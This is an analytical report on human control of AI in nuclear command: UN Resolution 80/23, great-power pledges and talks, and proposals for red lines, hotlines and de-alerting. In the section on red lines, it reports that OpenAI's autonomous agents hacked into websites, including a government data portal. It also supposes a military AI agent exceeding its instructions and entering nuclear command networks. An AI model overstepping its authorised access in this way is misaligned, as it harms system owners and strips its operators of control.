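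Section 1638 is closer to an engineering requirement, because the designers of launch equipment can check whether it needs a person to act before it will work. Congress also controls the Pentagon's budget and can ask how a new system complies. But the section binds only the United States, and Congress can repeal it. Russia and China also cannot check whether the United States follows it.

None of these promises covers AI that searches for a rival's submarines or mobile missiles.

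### A UN resolution that no nuclear-armed state supported

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons by themselves, and to tell international forums voluntarily how they put this into practice, so far as national security allows. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

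Besides addressing nuclear launch, the resolution warns that AI could distort the information leaders receive, shorten the time they have to respond and produce false outputs. It asks states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. It also recommends exploring how AI could help verify nuclear disarmament.

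France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the nine states that voted against, according to RSIS, a Singapore research school. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

The votes are puzzling because the resolution welcomes promises that some of these states had already made. It notes the US-Chinese statement, and it notes British and French policy in almost the same words as the 2022 working paper. So the votes do not show that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons.

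The United States did explain its vote against a companion resolution on military AI in general. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US delegation said the companion text might lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The same objection could apply to Resolution 80/23, although the delegation was not discussing that resolution.

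That cannot be the whole explanation for France and Britain, which did not vote against the companion resolution. According to United Nations records, only Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States did. France and Britain therefore probably objected to something specific to nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the opening line of the nuclear resolution, which calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, or to the request to report on nuclear command to international forums. These are guesses from the text, and either government may have had other reasons.

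*The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, calls the resolution a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons. That divide remained a year later. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, at a meeting that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations* (2026).

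### Talks without a missile treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026, which left the United States and Russia with no treaty limiting their deployed nuclear weapons. The previous autumn, Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did too. Donald Trump called the idea "good", but the United States had not answered when the treaty lapsed, according to a Reuters report relayed by Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site. Russia then said that neither side was bound any longer.

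US officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva later that month. TRT World's *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva* reports that one official called talks among the five recognised nuclear powers "the next logical, natural step". China's ambassador answered that it was not "fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect his country to join three-way arms talks, given its smaller arsenal. In March a US under secretary of state told senators that China had refused to discuss nuclear reductions.

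The five recognised nuclear powers are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Russian ambassador said their experts hoped to meet in New York during the NPT review conference in April and May but had not finished arranging the meeting, according to the Russian state media report *Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC* (Sputnik, 2026). By November the nuclear-weapon states were consulting, according to *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (Arms Control Association, 2026).

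This forum is an attractive place to discuss AI because all five members have at least signed the 2022 promise to prevent unauthorised or unintended use. But according to an analysis of US policy from the European Leadership Network, a European security group, China treats the forum as a substitute for direct talks with the United States. A five-way meeting could then become a reason not to hold the two-way talks that a US-Chinese agreement on AI would need.

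On 16 July, Nobel laureates, scientists, religious leaders and policymakers adopted the Rome Declaration at a meeting in Rome centred on an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV. The declaration calls for a treaty banning the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. It also calls for longer decision times, better crisis communications and "fail-safe reviews", in which each state checks whether AI could take over or manipulate its nuclear forces.

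The word "reckless" makes the proposed treaty easy to support but hard to apply, because a government that put AI into early warning would say it had done so carefully, and an inspector could not measure recklessness. The declaration's smaller proposals are more practical, and the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends that governments start on them without waiting for a treaty. It also still urges the five powers to develop a common agenda on human control.

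### From Washington to Shenzhen

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both countries' versions, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one says "AI" throughout.

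Neither text mentioned nuclear weapons in its lines on AI. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the announcement did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments would settle the details at the November meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group (APEC) in Shenzhen.

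The Shenzhen meeting produced one written statement on nuclear weapons and one spoken claim about military AI. Trump, Xi and Putin issued the written statement on 19 November. It repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The full text published by the Greek news site Newsbomb does not mention AI.

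The claim about military AI came the next day from the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also describes the agreement as covering any "major military operation". The first wording would cover a drone choosing a single truck as a target, but the second might not.

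Bessent's version is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers non-nuclear weapons. If China accepted it, an AI system would not be allowed to decide by itself to bomb an early-warning radar, an attack that could turn a conventional war nuclear. But it requires only that humans be "involved", whereas Biden and Xi promised "control". Someone who switches on a swarm of drones in the morning is involved in whatever they attack that afternoon, even without choosing the targets.

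It is also much weaker evidence of an agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". That remark is consistent with Bessent's account but does not mention military decisions. A diplomat who later accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would have no agreed text to cite.

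Trump told APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A binding agreement seems unlikely while that is US policy, even if inspectors could reliably verify it.

### How a promise can work without inspectors

A pledge can influence how a weapon is designed. An officer who writes the requirements for a new launch console has to decide whether the crew must act before a weapon can be launched. If national policy demands human action, the easiest course is to copy that demand into the contract. Engineers then design the console, the manuals and the training around a crew. A later government could still remove the human step, but it would have to buy new equipment and retrain people, which would take time. Nuclear command systems stay in service for decades, so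 a pledge made before the requirements are written could have a lasting effect.

This works best for a rule that engineers can apply, such as "no launch without a human action," which can go straight into a contract. If the contract required only "human control," the contractor would have to ask what that meant.

Promises also make it riskier to cheat in secret. Suppose 200 people know about a hidden automated launch system, and each has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 33%. If a law against such systems persuaded more of them that they ought to speak, and raised each person's chance to 0.5%, the chance of exposure would rise to about 63%. In the earlier example of the compliance condition, a state that would gain from undetected automation complied if the chance of detection was at least a third. A law could therefore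 help enforce itself without inspectors, at least in a democracy, though in a dictatorship both percentages might be close to zero.

Breaking a public promise may also lose a leader support at home and abroad, though the US record gives mixed evidence on how much. The Biden administration adopted the "human in the loop" policy in 2022, and the Trump administration restated it in similar terms in May 2026, although it had reversed many of its predecessor's positions. Perhaps the promise had become politically hard to drop, or perhaps both presidents wanted to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons in their own hands. But the United States voted for the general UN resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, with no obvious penalty.

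Rivals who have agreed on a text can use it to question each other's conduct. Before November 2024, an American diplomat worried about a Chinese warning system had no Chinese statement on AI and nuclear decisions to quote. Now the diplomat can ask how the system fits Xi's commitment. China may refuse to answer, but it can less easily dismiss the question as American interference.

### Did leaders give up anything they wanted?

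Critics usually object that these pledges are symbolic, because leaders promised not to do something they didn't want to do anyway. Singer's account of confident leaders implies this, as does McGuire's recollection that Pentagon officials in 2021 could not see why anyone would use AI for nuclear decisions.

The armed forces have given up very little. In March 2026, more than a year after the US-Chinese statement, the head of US Strategic Command said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, as quoted by the Arms Control Association. The pledge allowed this because it covered only the final decision.

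A cheap promise also gives a rival little information. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that another country's leader wants automated launch. A leader who does not want it would certainly sign a pledge, and one who does would sign 90% of the time in order to look harmless. After the signature, the chance that this leader wants automation is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9%

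The signature has barely changed the estimate. The vote on Resolution 80/23 suggests that refusing to sign is no more revealing, since France and Britain voted against the resolution despite having promised human control three years earlier.

The objection is right about the present but less convincing about the future. If better AI makes automated launch more tempting, a promise made by a leader who had no wish to automate can restrain a successor who does. That is a good reason to write the rule down early, before any military has a system it wants to keep, though the argument would be stronger if the promises were harder to withdraw.

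China may also have given something up by agreeing to the 2024 statement. The United States had spent months trying to overcome China's resistance to nuclear arms talks, and the first formal US-Chinese talks on AI, in May 2024, apparently did not touch on nuclear decisions. Xi's agreement to mention AI and nuclear weapons in one sentence was a small concession. But the official-level nuclear talks had already stalled, and the statement did not restart them.

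The best evidence that the pledges change what governments do would be a military system cancelled or redesigned because of one, but secrecy would probably hide any such case. On the public evidence, the pledges mostly record a preference that leaders already had, and their main value is that they make that preference a little harder to abandon.

### Red lines for attacks on nuclear command

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed rules for less obvious cases. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals, which neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed.

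Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and on autonomous AI attacks against nuclear command systems. He also proposed protecting energy, finance and healthcare systems.

They warn that a military AI agent could exceed its instructions. While searching foreign networks for ordinary intelligence, it might get into a system that carries nuclear orders and start interfering with it. The targeted country would have trouble telling whether a government had ordered this. Commercial AI has already done something similar on a smaller scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has admitted that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Nothing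 suggests that those agents could have entered a nuclear command network, but the episode shows that agents do not always follow their developer's instructions.

This red line has a better chance than a ban on AI targeting software, because a state that breaks it can hurt itself. No government gains from a cyberattack it did not choose to make on a nuclear rival. Even a leader who plans to attack nuclear command in a war would want to choose when. Each state therefore has its own reason to control such agents, whether or not it trusts the other to do the same.

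The proposal also removes an excuse. Without it, a state that had ordered an attack could say that a machine had malfunctioned and that nobody was to blame. If both states have promised that only humans can start such attacks, a state that blames a machine is admitting that it broke its promise, and the victim can demand compensation or changes to the system.

But Sisson's rule would still allow a human to order an attack on nuclear command, as most teams with the cyber exploit eventually did in Schneider's war game. A pledge never to attack nuclear command would cover those attacks too. However, it would ask states to give up an option they may badly want, and a victim could easily mistake spying for an attack, because both begin by breaking into the network. Sisson's narrower rule is more likely to win agreement but would prevent fewer attacks.

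### What a hotline can do in the time available

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One side could use it to say that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation, before the other side treated it as an act of war.

China and the United States already have a military crisis line, but its record is discouraging. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States, Chinese officials refused to take American calls. Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, attributes this to a hierarchy in which junior officers cannot speak until the top leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". That could be too slow in a nuclear crisis, because a US president facing a missile warning may have less than ten minutes to respond.

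A new telephone would not solve that problem, but the two governments could agree in advance on a few standard messages that a duty officer may send without asking for permission, such as "we have lost control of a system and are shutting it down". China's leaders would have to delegate very little authority, since they would already have approved the messages. Regular tests would show whether anyone answered.

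The caller might also be lying. Suppose a government finds a rival's AI agents in its nuclear command network and thinks it equally likely that they are there by accident or on purpose. The rival calls to say that it was an accident. If an innocent rival would always make that call and an attacker would make it 60% of the time, the call lowers the chance that the intrusion is deliberate only from 50% to about 38%.

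The call is more useful if it includes something the listener can check. Suppose the rival promises to stop the agents within ten minutes and they do stop. If a rival would make and keep that promise in 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, the chance that this is a deliberate attack falls to about 6%. The check would fail against an attacker who had already finished and would lose nothing by stopping. It would also fail if the caller could no longer control the agents, which is when a warning is most needed.

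A hotline can therefore work between rivals who distrust each other, provided that both fear an accidental war and that the message leads to something the other side can see. A message that merely claims innocence depends on the recipient's trust. The two governments had not yet decided what the September channel would carry, so it could end up carrying either kind of message.

### Definitions, notices and slower launches

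Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy. *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature by the Arms Control Association, likewise argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into working safeguards.

The European Leadership Network suggests that, at a minimum, decision-makers should know when an assessment comes from AI, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. Lin's fully automated chain would fail this test. But governments could still disagree about how much time is enough.

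States might make faster progress toward a shared definition by discussing hypothetical cases. Officials could describe an invented system, such as one that gives a general 90 seconds to cancel a strike, and each side could say whether that system would satisfy its policy. Neither side would reveal anything about its real equipment. The resulting definition would help honest governments avoid misunderstandings, but it would not restrain a dishonest one, which could accept the definition and ignore it. Shared definitions are easy to negotiate, but states must trust each other before relying on them.

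Advance notices depend less on trust. The Vienna Document, a European agreement from the end of the Cold War, requires states to exchange military information and announce major exercises. The European Leadership Network proposes extending this to exercises that involve autonomous systems. Satellites can often detect an exercise, so a state that failed to announce one would risk exposure, although satellite images could not show which software was flying the drones.

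Reducing reliance on prompt launch needs the least trust of all, at least for a state with a secure second-strike force. "De-alerting" means lengthening the preparation a weapon needs before it can fire. If crews needed two hours to ready a missile, a false alarm that officers cleared up in 20 minutes could not cause a launch. This protects the state whether or not its rival does the same, and it works against false alarms from any source, including faulty AI. Kimball of the Arms Control Association also wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation and to agree that nuclear weapons serve only to deter nuclear attack. Such an agreement would rely much more on trust, because it would not physically prevent anyone from firing first.

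A state can also conduct fail-safe reviews on its own. Its experts can examine everything, including what it keeps secret from foreign inspectors. A rival would learn only that a review had taken place and would have to trust the results, but the state would still be less likely to fire by mistake. The state would need to repeat the reviews as the software changes.

De-alerting is harder for a state whose missiles sit in silos that an enemy could destroy, because missiles that need two hours of preparation may not survive long enough to fire. It can also create a race in a crisis, because if one state starts to ready its missiles as a precaution, its rival may see preparations for an attack and hurry to do the same. Submarines reduce both problems, because a state that keeps some at sea can leave its other weapons off alert during a crisis.
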